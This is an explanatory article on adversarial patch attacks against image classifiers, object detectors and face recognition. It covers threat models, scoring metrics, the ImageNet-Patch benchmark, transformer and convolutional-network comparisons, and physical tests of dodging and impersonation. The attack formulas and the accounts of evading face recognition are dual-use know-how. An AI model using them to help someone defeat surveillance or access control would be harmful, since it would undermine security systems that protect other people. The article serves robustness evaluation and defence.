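# Adversarial patch attacks on neural networks: measuring robustness according to the attacker's goal

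## What a patch attack is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set freely to make a computer vision model fail. It is often a printed sticker or poster placed in view of a camera. The model may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, an object detector, which draws and labels a box around each object, or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Patches are one kind of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a trained neural network give a wrong output. Most work on adversarial examples concerns changes spread over the whole image and too faint for people to notice, whereas a patch covers a small area and is usually easy to see.

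Standard robustness scores measure how often a model stays correct when every pixel may change slightly. A model can score well on them and still fail when a sticker covers a few per cent of the image. Whether a patch attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. A sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster" works for an attacker who wanted that label, but it may not help one who wants to walk past a camera without setting off a person detector.

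### The patch of 2017

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the general form of the attack, a sticker designed to make a classifier output the attacker's chosen label in any scene, even if the attacker doesn't know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. Some earlier attacks were also confined to a fixed part of the image. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, but each pair suited only one face and one orientation. In the best-known demonstration from the 2017 paper, VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was added to the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

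One photograph can't show how reliably a patch works, so they also ran a larger test on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared a patch built against one classifier, a patch built against five at once, a patch built against four and tried on a fifth, and, as a control, an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images and measured how often the attack succeeded. The ordinary picture did poorly by comparison, which rules out the explanation that any picture of a toaster would have worked as well.

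The authors attribute the patch's effect to salience. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and optimisation can produce a pattern more conspicuous than any real object. This remains a conjecture, since none of the four conditions tests it directly.

The patch also worked after the authors printed it on a standard colour printer. Against Demitasse, a third-party phone app that they had not used to build the patch, it worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

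Brown and colleagues point out that their patches had to be much larger than those of less ambitious attacks. Su and colleagues, for example, had fooled a classifier on most of a set of 32×32 images by changing one pixel in each, or 0.1% of the image, but they accepted any wrong label and tailored the change to each image. Comparing patch sizes between two papers is therefore of little use unless the attackers had the same goal and the same freedom to fit the patch to each image.

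### Two threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Carlini and colleagues made it a principle in 2019 that anyone who evaluates a defence should spell out all three, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts. For faint changes to a whole image, the usual statement is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

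Here x is the image, written as a list of numbers, y is the correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct one. δ is the perturbation, with one small change for every value in the image, and ε is the budget. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation. Its three common versions are L∞, the largest change to any single value; L2, the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes); and L0, the number of changed pixels.

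These norms are convenient for optimisation, but they fit neither human perception nor the changes that an attacker can make in practice, according to the *Overview* in the documentation for HEART, an open-source Python library for testing models under attack. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) also describes whole-image perturbations as unrealistic for physical attacks. Someone without access to the camera can stick something on a road sign but can't adjust every pixel that the camera records.

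The patch threat model uses a different formula:

x_adv = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

M is a mask of the same size as the image, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The patch therefore replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The symbol δ now stands for the patch's pixel values instead of a difference. Those values may lie anywhere in the valid range, so ε is replaced by a patch budget, which limits the patch's size, shape, number and position. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, a defence for object detectors, write the same idea as an addition with a mask. They contrast a typical whole-image budget of 4/255 per value with a bound of about 1 inside the patch, which barely restricts values on a scale from 0 to 1.

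The limit is therefore on the patch's area, not its visibility. Attackers still have reason to be discreet. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, observe that most people would take a few stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, whereas a printed poster covering the whole sign would look highly suspicious. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that a person who does notice a patch may take it for art. A small area limit is a rough proxy for what would go unchallenged in the street.

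The attacker may also fix the patch's position, leave it to chance or optimise it. Wu and colleagues defined an abstract attack in which the attacker can place a rectangle of fixed dimensions anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes an attack that optimises pattern and location together, and cites evidence that patches made for one image are stronger than universal patches, which have to work on nearly all images. A test that uses only universal patches in random places can therefore overstate a model's robustness to an attacker who tailors the pattern to the image and chooses its location.

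Universal patches matter all the same, because the attacker does not need to know the image in advance. Somebody can build one patch, publish it, and leave others to print it. Brown and colleagues obtained theirs from this objective:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch p and pastes the result into image x at location l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target label ŷ. E is the average over many random images, locations and transformations, and p̂ is the patch that makes this average highest. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, and averaging over transformations helps it keep working after it is printed and photographed.

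This kind of averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues had developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and used it to make 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. Because EOT optimises an average, a patch can do well overall and still fail under some of the conditions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (2021), Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues studied how a patch's success depends on how closely the conditions it is used in match those it was optimised for. They found that patch size mattered most. They also found that a patch optimised over a wide range of rotations was passable at many angles but weaker at any one of them than a specialised patch. *AdvScene* (2026) examines how well one fixed patch works as the camera moves around a real scene.

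### A worked example

A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and, with three colour channels, 150,528 values, which here range from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 8/255, a faint change of about 3% of the range. The Euclidean norm of the perturbation is then 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2.

Now suppose the attacker has a free patch of 32×32 pixels. It covers 1,024 pixels, 2% of the image, and contains 3,072 values. If every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the norm is √3,072, or about 55.4. Over a mid-grey background, no value can change by more than 0.5, so the maximum is about 27.7. The patch's top left corner can be in any of 193 columns and 193 rows, which gives 37,249 positions.

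| | Every value changes by 8/255 | Free 32×32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 2% |
| Largest change to one value | 0.031 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | 12.2 | up to 55.4 |
| Possible positions | 1 | 37,249 |

A model that resists every change of up to 8/255 per value will resist a patch only if the patch also stays within 8/255 of the background, which makes it a barely visible square. Raising this limit, the L∞ budget, does not solve the problem, because it would have to be 1 to include all patches, and a budget of 1 allows every possible image, including pictures of other objects. No classifier could or should keep the same label for all of them.

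The Euclidean norm works a little better. A guarantee up to a norm of 12.2 would cover any patch of 7×7 pixels, whose norm is at most 12.1, but such a patch fills only a tenth of one per cent of the image. A guarantee up to 55.4 would cover the 32×32 patch, but it would also have to cover a change of about 36/255 to every value in the image, which is a much stricter requirement than resisting a sticker. Conversely, resistance to every 32×32 patch does not imply resistance to faint changes across all 50,176 pixels.

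Wu and colleagues tested this with a face recognition model trained to identify ten people. They used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. One version, trained in stages up to 8/255, kept 69% accuracy against a 20-step norm-bounded attack of that size. Against adversarial eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the pixels, every version fell below 40% once the attack ran long enough. They also tried randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. At its highest noise setting, it kept 83% accuracy at the largest Euclidean budget tested. Against the eyeglasses, accuracy with smoothing was below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak.

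The gap was narrower for stickers on stop signs, where the best smoothed model stayed slightly above 60%, although this test had only 40 signs. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, that norm-bounded attacks are too hard for a model to learn from or that they are the wrong attacks to train on. They favour the second because the models held up much better against the attacks used in their training.

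Li and colleagues found, however, that norm-based training made object detectors somewhat more robust to patches. Their own method trains on faint global noise and patches together. A good score for small norms is thus weak evidence of robustness to patches, and strong evidence requires a test with patches.

### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for these attacks. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Testers make this strong assumption to see how the system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send queries and read the answers.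 A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

Early patches were white-box attacks, including those in the main experiments of Brown and colleagues and in LaVAN, a concurrent attack in purely digital images. PatchAttack later used reinforcement learning to build patches in the black-box setting, according to *PatchCleanser* (2021).

An attacker without access to the target model can also build the patch on a different model and hope that it works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. HEART's *Glossary* lists its advantages as full access to the substitute model, preparation that attracts no attention, and the possibility of succeeding at the first attempt on the real target. Brown and colleagues used a transfer attack, which they called black-box, when they optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth.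 The test was fairly mild because all five were ImageNet classifiers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), separates transfer between architectures from transfer between datasets and between tasks, and Brown and colleagues' experiment covers only transfer between architectures.

### Scoring a classifier

Clean accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model answers correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share that it answers correctly under attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack meets a stated success condition. A targeted attack succeeds when the model gives the specific wrong output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong output.

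A robustness measurement must also specify which images to count. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on only the samples that the model answered correctly before the attack. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and none of the images contains a toaster. An attacker then adds a patch designed to make the classifier answer "toaster". Of the 90 images classified correctly before the attack, 54 keep their correct label, 26 are labeled "toaster" and 10 get some other wrong label. Of the 10 images misclassified before the attack, 4 are labeled "toaster" and 6 get other wrong labels.

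| Result under the patch | All 100 images | The 90 first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 54% (robust accuracy) | 60% (adversarial accuracy) |
| Any wrong label (untargeted ASR) | 46% | 40% |
| "Toaster" (targeted ASR) | 30% | 29% |

One patch on one model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 46%, 40%, 30% or 29%, depending on the definition. The 46% includes ten images that the model misclassified before the attack. If the classifier is poor, such errors can account for most of the ASR. For example, if clean accuracy is 60%, even a patch that changes no predictions has an untargeted ASR of 40% over all images. The survey by Guo and colleagues defines ASR as successful adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples. This definition does not specify whether to count images that were already misclassified.

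The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier has a clean accuracy of 60% and keeps 48 of every 60 correct answers under attack. Its robust accuracy is 48%, lower than the 54% of the classifier above, but its adversarial accuracy is 80%, higher than the other's 60%. Robust accuracy is the more useful figure for a buyer who wants to know how many answers will be right under attack, while adversarial accuracy is a better guide to how much harm the patch itself does.

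Robust accuracy is also ambiguous in another way. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives the standard definition for norm-bounded attacks as the fraction of samples whose prediction stays correct under any perturbation within the budget. Testers measure accuracy only under the attacks they ran. This figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could only lower it. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof covers every patch within the budget, is a lower limit.

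The same paper recommends plotting robust accuracy against a growing budget instead of reporting it at a single budget. For patches, the natural budget is area, and Brown and colleagues had in effect drawn such a curve when they plotted attack success against the patch's share of the image.

A curve of this kind still needs a control, because any object placed over the middle of a picture may hide features the classifier uses. HEART's documentation therefore advises testers to mask or blur the same area and compare the results, which separates the effect of the patch's pattern from that of occlusion.

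### Scoring a detector

A detector outputs boxes, so a tester must first decide when a box counts as correct. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two boxes or regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box measures 100×100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels to the right. They overlap on 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33. At the common threshold of 0.5, a tester would accept the first box and reject the second.

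Average precision (AP) is the area under a detector's precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The curve plots precision against recall as the tester lowers the confidence threshold for accepting boxes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes.

Suppose a set of images contains four people in total. The detector outputs correct boxes with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and a false box with confidence 0.7, and it misses the fourth person. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, each correct one raises recall by a quarter, and precision after each correct box is 1, 1 and 0.75. Adding a quarter of each precision gives an AP of 0.69.

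Attacks change this figure in ways that can mislead:

- If a patch removes the box at 0.8, AP falls to 0.42. This is a hiding attack, in which the detector misses an object that is there.
- If a patch instead creates a false person with confidence 0.95, AP falls to 0.44. This is an appearing attack, and on AP alone it is nearly indistinguishable from the hiding attack.
- If a patch lowers the confidence of the second person from 0.8 to 0.3, AP falls only to 0.60. But a camera system that discards boxes below 0.5 will miss that person just as surely as if the box had vanished.
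- If a patch creates a thousand false boxes with confidence 0.1, AP stays at 0.69, because they all rank below the last correct box. The extra boxes may still slow the system down.

Guo and colleagues therefore list separate measures for detectors alongside the drop in mAP, including the share of objects that disappear and the increase in false detections.

### Seven things an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by three broad objectives. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs that serve their purpose. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other users from getting timely and reliable results. This category includes energy-latency attacks, which increase computing time and power use. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains information about the model or its training data, and patches play little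 part in this.

These categories are too broad to guide the choice of metric. Hiding a pedestrian and making a detector report one that isn't there are both integrity violations, but a tester has to count different things to detect them. HEART's *Attack Types* divides attacks on detectors into five goals: making objects appear, hiding them, causing them to be mislocated, causing them to be misclassified, and flooding the detector with so many objects that it becomes unusable.

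HEART's overview also states that "accuracy must be measured according to the desired goal." For an untargeted attack, the tester measures how far the output deviates from the correct answers, and for a targeted attack, how well it matches the attacker's chosen class. For a hiding attack, the tester compares the output with an answer key that omits the hidden object, so a close match means the attack succeeded. For denial of service, the tester can count the objects in the output. The following list includes these goals and two more that involve a measurement or a physical system.

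| Attacker's goal | Condition for success | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen label | The model outputs that label | Targeted ASR |
| Any error | The output is wrong in any way | Robust accuracy or untargeted ASR |
| Hiding | No accepted box covers an object that is there | Share of objects missed at the confidence threshold in use |
| Appearing | An accepted box shows an object that is not there | Rate of false detections |
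| Delay | Processing takes longer than the system can afford | Number of boxes and time per image |
| A false measurement | A distance, angle or region is wrong by a stated amount | Error in metres or degrees; IoU for regions |
| A chosen action | The whole system does what the attacker wanted | System-level success rate |

Targeted perturbations are also often harder to make than untargeted ones, according to HEART's documentation, because the model has to mistake an airplane for one particular class rather than whichever class is closest. A low targeted ASR therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from an attacker who would accept any mistake.

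A finding about one attacker goal may also not hold for another. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector shown a toaster patch would report a toaster and that its other detections would not change. HEART's overview reproduces images from Lian and colleagues in which a detector no longer draws boxes around parked planes, even though the patches lie next to the planes, not on them. The two are compatible because Brown and colleagues were considering a patch that forces a label, whereas Lian and colleagues built patches to hide objects.

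For the last two goals, the share of wrong answers is an unsuitable measure. HEART gives the example of an adversarial billboard by Kong and colleagues that shifted a driving model's predicted steering angle by up to 17 degrees. Whether such a shift matters depends on the road. With a steady error of 10 degrees and one metre of free space at its side, a car leaves its lane after 5.75 metres. HEART gives the time as slightly more than a second at 30 km/h, but dividing the distance by the speed gives about 0.7 seconds. The error in degrees measures the false reading, but to know whether the attacker has forced the car out of its lane, a tester must also model the car's motion, including any correction by the driver or the control software within those 5.75 metres.

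## Forcing a chosen label on an image or face classifier

Brown and colleagues optimised their toaster patches against particular classifiers. Repeating this for every new model is slow because each patch takes many passes through the model and careful tuning. A badly tuned patch also makes the model look more robust than it is. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, optimised ten patches once and published them, so anyone can paste the same patches into test images and count how often they work.

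### A fixed set of patches

Each patch measures 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image, or about 5% of the area, and has its own target label, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues optimised every patch on three classifiers at once (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), because a pattern that works on three different networks is more likely to work on a fourth. They used a form of EOT that rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis. The patch size stayed fixed, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the patches work from further away.

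They then pasted each patch, again with random rotations and shifts, into 5,000 ImageNet photographs, for a total of 50,000 attacked images. RobustBench, a public ranking of models under norm-bounded attacks, uses the same 5,000 photographs, so a reader can directly compare a model's scores under the two kinds of attack.

The benchmark has three measures:

C_k = E[ A_k(x, y; θ) ]

R_k = E[ A_k(x ⊕ Tδ, y; θ) ]

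S_k = E[ A_k(x ⊕ Tδ, y_t; θ) ]

A_k(x, y; θ) equals 1 if label y is among the k labels that model θ ranks highest for image x, and 0 otherwise. ⊕ means pasting the patch δ into the image after a random rotation and shift T. The correct label is y, and the attacker's label is y_t. E is the average over the test images and, in the last two lines, also over the transformations. C_k is clean accuracy, R_k is robust accuracy and S_k is the targeted ASR. R_k and S_k come from the same attacked images and differ only in the label the tester looks for.

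With k = 1, an image can count towards R₁ or S₁ but not both, except for the few photographs that show the target object. The remainder, 1 − R₁ − S₁, is the share of images given some other wrong label. With a larger k, one image can count towards both. SqueezeNet's R₅ of 0.259 and S₅ of 0.865, for example, add up to more than 1. A high S₅ means that the patch often puts the attacker's label in the top five, but the correct label may still be there too. S₁ is the relevant measure for a system that acts only on the first label.

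### How 127 models fared

Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models and reported 15 of them in detail, in five groups. The first group contains the three networks they used to make the patches, and the second contains three ordinary networks they had not used for this. The third contains three versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that Salman, Engstrom and Wong and their respective colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. The fourth contains models from work on resisting ordinary image changes such as blur, and the fifth contains models trained on much more data than usual. The table gives two models from each group.

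| Model | Group | C₁ | R₁ | S₁ | S₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Used to build the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| ResNet18 | Used to build the patches | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | Standard | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | Adversarially trained | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
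| ResNet-50 (Wong) | Adversarially trained | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Zhang | Ordinary image changes | 56.6% | 19.1% | 9.3% | 33.0% |
| Hendrycks | Ordinary image changes | 76.9% | 63.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| Yalniz | More data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Mahajan | More data | 73.5% | 50.7% | 10.4% | 49.1% |

The patches seldom forced the chosen label on the standard networks, but they lowered accuracy by 20 to 28 percentage points. GoogLeNet ranked the attacker's label first in only 9% of cases but in its top ten in 48%, so the patches were moving its predictions toward that label, usually without making it the top prediction.

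Adversarial training almost eliminated the targeted effect, with an S₁ of at most 0.5% in all three models. Pintor and colleagues describe these models' loss of accuracy as similar to the standard group's, but by their figures it was smaller, at 13 to 16 percentage points. The adversarially trained models were also less accurate before the attack, and MobileNet, which was not adversarially trained, gave more correct answers under attack than any of them. More training data was associated with the best scores, but not reliably, as the Mahajan model shows.

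Random patches served as the control for all 127 models. Under these patches, robust accuracy was nearly a linear function of clean accuracy, so a tester could have predicted it from clean accuracy alone. The relation was looser under the optimised patches. The adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy than the linear fit predicted, but their advantage was smaller than under the norm-bounded attacks they had trained on.

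Pintor and colleagues call the benchmark a preliminary evaluation and acknowledge that attacking the tested model directly would be more accurate. A patch optimised on GoogLeNet could well push GoogLeNet's S₁ far above 9%, given how the patches affected the three networks they were optimised on. R₁, like any accuracy measured under particular attacks, is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and S₁ is a lower limit on how often a patch attacker could force the chosen label. The ranking also depends on the choice of source networks, because a model may do well merely by having little in common with AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet rather than by resisting patches.

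### When the ranking reverses

Suppose a tester pastes a targeted patch into 1,000 images, none of which shows the target object, and runs two models on them.

| Result under attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 500 | 400 |
| Attacker's label | 450 | 50 |
| Some other wrong label | 50 | 550 |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Untargeted ASR | 50% | 60% |
| Targeted ASR | 45% | 5% |

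A is the better model against an attacker who wants any error, but B is better by a factor of nine against one who needs a particular label. B makes more errors, but only one in twelve of them produces the attacker's chosen label, compared with nine in ten of A's. The owner should probably prefer A if the models sort holiday photographs, but should prefer B if the attacker's label opens a gate.

The same reversal occurs in real models. In the table of results above, the Mahajan model has a higher robust accuracy than Salman's ResNet-50 (50.7% against 48.6%), but the patches made it predict their target label in 10.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the ResNet-50. A buyer worried about targeted attacks who compared only published robust accuracy would choose the model more vulnerable to them.

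Both scores in the example come from a single patch. An attacker who wanted any error would optimise the patch for that, so the 50% and 60% may underestimate how vulnerable the two models are to untargeted attacks. To compare models for two goals, a tester should build a separate patch for each goal.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead divides the image into a grid of squares, often 16×16 pixels each, and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each square draws on every other. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether this makes transformers harder or easier to fool with a patch.

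The first results favoured transformers. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found them more robust than convolutional networks to norm-bounded attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. A common explanation was that convolutional networks depend on local features, which a local disturbance can spoil, whereas transformers use the whole image. *Patch-Fool* (2022) disputes this view, arguing that it rests on attacks designed before transformers, and proposes attacks that exploit attention itself.

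Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size and accuracy, training both models in each pair with the same settings. They had found that training details such as the normalisation method could considerably change a network's vulnerability to patches, so it is hard to isolate the effect of architecture by comparing differently trained models. For each model and image, they optimised a patch that filled exactly one square of the transformer's grid, or 0.5% of the image. The fooling rate is the share of images that a model misclassifies under attack, out of those that both models in the pair classified correctly before the attack.

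| Condition | ResNet50 | DeiT-small (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarial square, any error | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Two adversarial squares, any error | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| One adversarial square, chosen label | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary corruption of all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The transformer was the more robust model under ordinary corruption such as noise and blur, but the less robust one under attack. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. The transformer can give little weight to a square that is merely corrupted, but an attacker can design a square that draws attention away from the rest of the image. As support, they report that two other architectures were about as robust as the convolutional networks: Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and Mixer, which has the same grid but no attention.

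A patch already optimised for one position becomes much less effective against a transformer when it is moved. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by one pixel, its fooling rate on DeiT-small dropped to about 0.3%. After a move of exactly 16 pixels, to the next square of the grid, the rate was still 8.4%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this sensitivity as a serious practical obstacle, since nobody can line up a sticker with a camera's pixel grid. However, when Gu and colleagues attacked at random positions off the grid, one patch still fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases, and the transformer remained more vulnerable than its convolutional counterpart.

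*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues that also matched size and training but found no clear difference in adversarial robustness, including under attacks with texture patches. Since both teams controlled for training, the different attacks most likely explain the disagreement. A patch with every pixel optimised on the transformer itself can exploit attention in a way that a more general patch may not.

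Recent results fit this reading. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, applied the ten published patches of Pintor and colleagues to ten classifiers. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for the transformer ViT-B/16, on which the patches forced their label in 0.7% of cases. The patches came from three convolutional networks, and Gu and colleagues had found that their own patches hardly transferred from one model to another. The small drop therefore suggests that the transformer resists ready-made patches, but it is no evidence about an attacker who has a copy of the model.

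Kumar and Agarwal also added image noise to the attacked pictures. Accuracy fell much further, to 12.5% for ResNet-50 and 62.8% for ViT-B/16 under the most harmful kind of noise. They did not test noise alone, so it may account for part of this loss. The targeted ASR is better evidence of the patches' effect, because noise alone should not favour the attacker's label. It rose from 7.0% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and from 0.7% to 5.7% for ViT-B/16. Tests on clean photographs may therefore understate how well a patch works on noisy images, such as those from a cheap camera at night.

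Transferred patches can sometimes succeed even on transformers. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) applied patch techniques from convolutional networks to four transformers that decide whether a picture shows a person. The ASR ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%. All four models share the same basic design and differ mainly in their pre-training, so a tester can infer little about a model's robustness from the fact that it is a transformer. The task also has only two possible answers, so any error produces the label the attacker wants. This makes forcing a label much easier than it is with ImageNet's thousand classes.

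### Avoiding recognition and passing for someone else

In face recognition, an untargeted attack is called dodging, where a person tries not to be recognised as themselves, and a targeted attack is called impersonation, where they try to be taken for a particular other person. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), tested both with printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6% of the face image. They trained one network to recognise ten people and another to recognise 143, and both sets included the same three researchers from the team. These three then wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression and small changes of pose.

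For dodging, they counted a photograph as a success if the network gave its highest probability to anyone but the wearer. Five of the six attempts succeeded in at least 97% of photographs. The sixth failed completely until they enlarged the frames to 10% of the image, and then succeeded in 80% of photographs. They suspect that the small network had learned to associate glasses with this man, the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs.

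They counted success at impersonation in two ways. The first required only that the target have the highest probability of anyone. The second also required that probability to exceed a threshold, below which a real system would reject the match.

| Network and threshold | Target | Target ranked first | Also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 0.85 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
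| 10 people, 0.85 | A co-author | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people, 0.85 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people, 0.90 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people, 0.90 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people, 0.90 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Adding a threshold creates a large difference between the first two rows, which are otherwise almost identical. The threshold matters even more for the weak attacks. A success rate of 16%, or about one in six, may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but none of those photographs would have opened it with the threshold in force.

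Operators choose a threshold by its false-accept rate (FAR), the share of cases in which the system accepts the wrong person. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR but rejects more genuine users. In the network for ten people, a threshold of 0.85 gave a FAR of zero on the test photographs, and the network still accepted 92.3% of genuine ones. In the larger network, a threshold of 0.90 gave a FAR of 0.4%, and the network accepted 92.0% of genuine photographs. When Sharif and colleagues tried to bring that FAR to zero, the larger network accepted only 41.4% of genuine photographs, which made it useless.

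These rates describe people who are not trying to deceive the system, so a low FAR does not guarantee protection against someone wearing a patch. Even at a FAR of zero, one of the authors passed for Milla Jovovich in nearly half of his photographs.

### The threshold works in opposite directions

Many current systems compare photographs instead of choosing among a fixed list of people. They convert each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accept two photographs as the same person if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds the threshold. Suppose a woman wearing a patch scores 0.40 against her own stored photograph and 0.45 against her intended victim's. At a threshold of 0.35, the system accepts her as the victim, so the impersonation succeeds, but it would also still accept her as herself, so the dodging fails. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.50 to lower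 the FAR, the system accepts her as neither, so the same patch with the same scores now succeeds at dodging and fails at impersonation.

Experiments with other kinds of attack support this. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) examines photographs that their owners have altered to escape recognition. With one standard method of alteration, dodging succeeded in 43.5% of cases at a FAR of 10%, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%. Dodging is easier at a lower FAR because the system requires a closer match before it recognises anyone.

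For impersonation the trend is the reverse, and attacks tend to succeed less often at stricter thresholds. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work in which systems accepted up to 28.2% of attempts with three-dimensional masks at a FAR of 0.1%, but rejected such masks at a FAR of 0.01%. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports that a baseline attack on Amazon's commercial face-comparison service succeeded in at most 0.6% of cases at a threshold of 99, though it did better at moderate thresholds. The paper's own attack, designed for strict thresholds, succeeded in over 92.8%. Neither case involves a patch, but the second suggests that an impersonation patch may fail at a strict threshold because its maker optimised it only to make the target the top match.

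A success rate for face recognition therefore means little without the attacker's goal and the FAR. Some studies still use no threshold. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), a study of patches against near-infrared cameras, separates the two goals but judges both by which person the system ranks first. This is reasonable for a camera that searches a list of suspects and shows an officer the best candidate, but it does not show whether a face-recognition lock would open. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, separates the attacker's goal from their knowledge and abilities. It covers systems with a fixed list of people and systems that also encounter people not on the list.

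### Recent physical tests

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested dodging against a commercial face-recognition camera whose internals they could not see. They optimised the patch on three open face-recognition models and showed it on a phone held near the user's mouth. Five volunteers tried five patches each, five times per patch, for 125 trials per method. An attempt succeeded if the camera did not identify the volunteer correctly. The best version of their attack succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same kind of screen.

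A phone in front of the mouth hides part of the face, so the result needs a control. Leonenkova and colleagues note that the camera still recognised people who held up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. They also checked the camera's confidence that a face was present, because preventing face detection is different from defeating recognition. That confidence was higher with their patches than with the earlier ones. The test covered only dodging, so the 56% result does not show whether a volunteer could have passed for somebody else.

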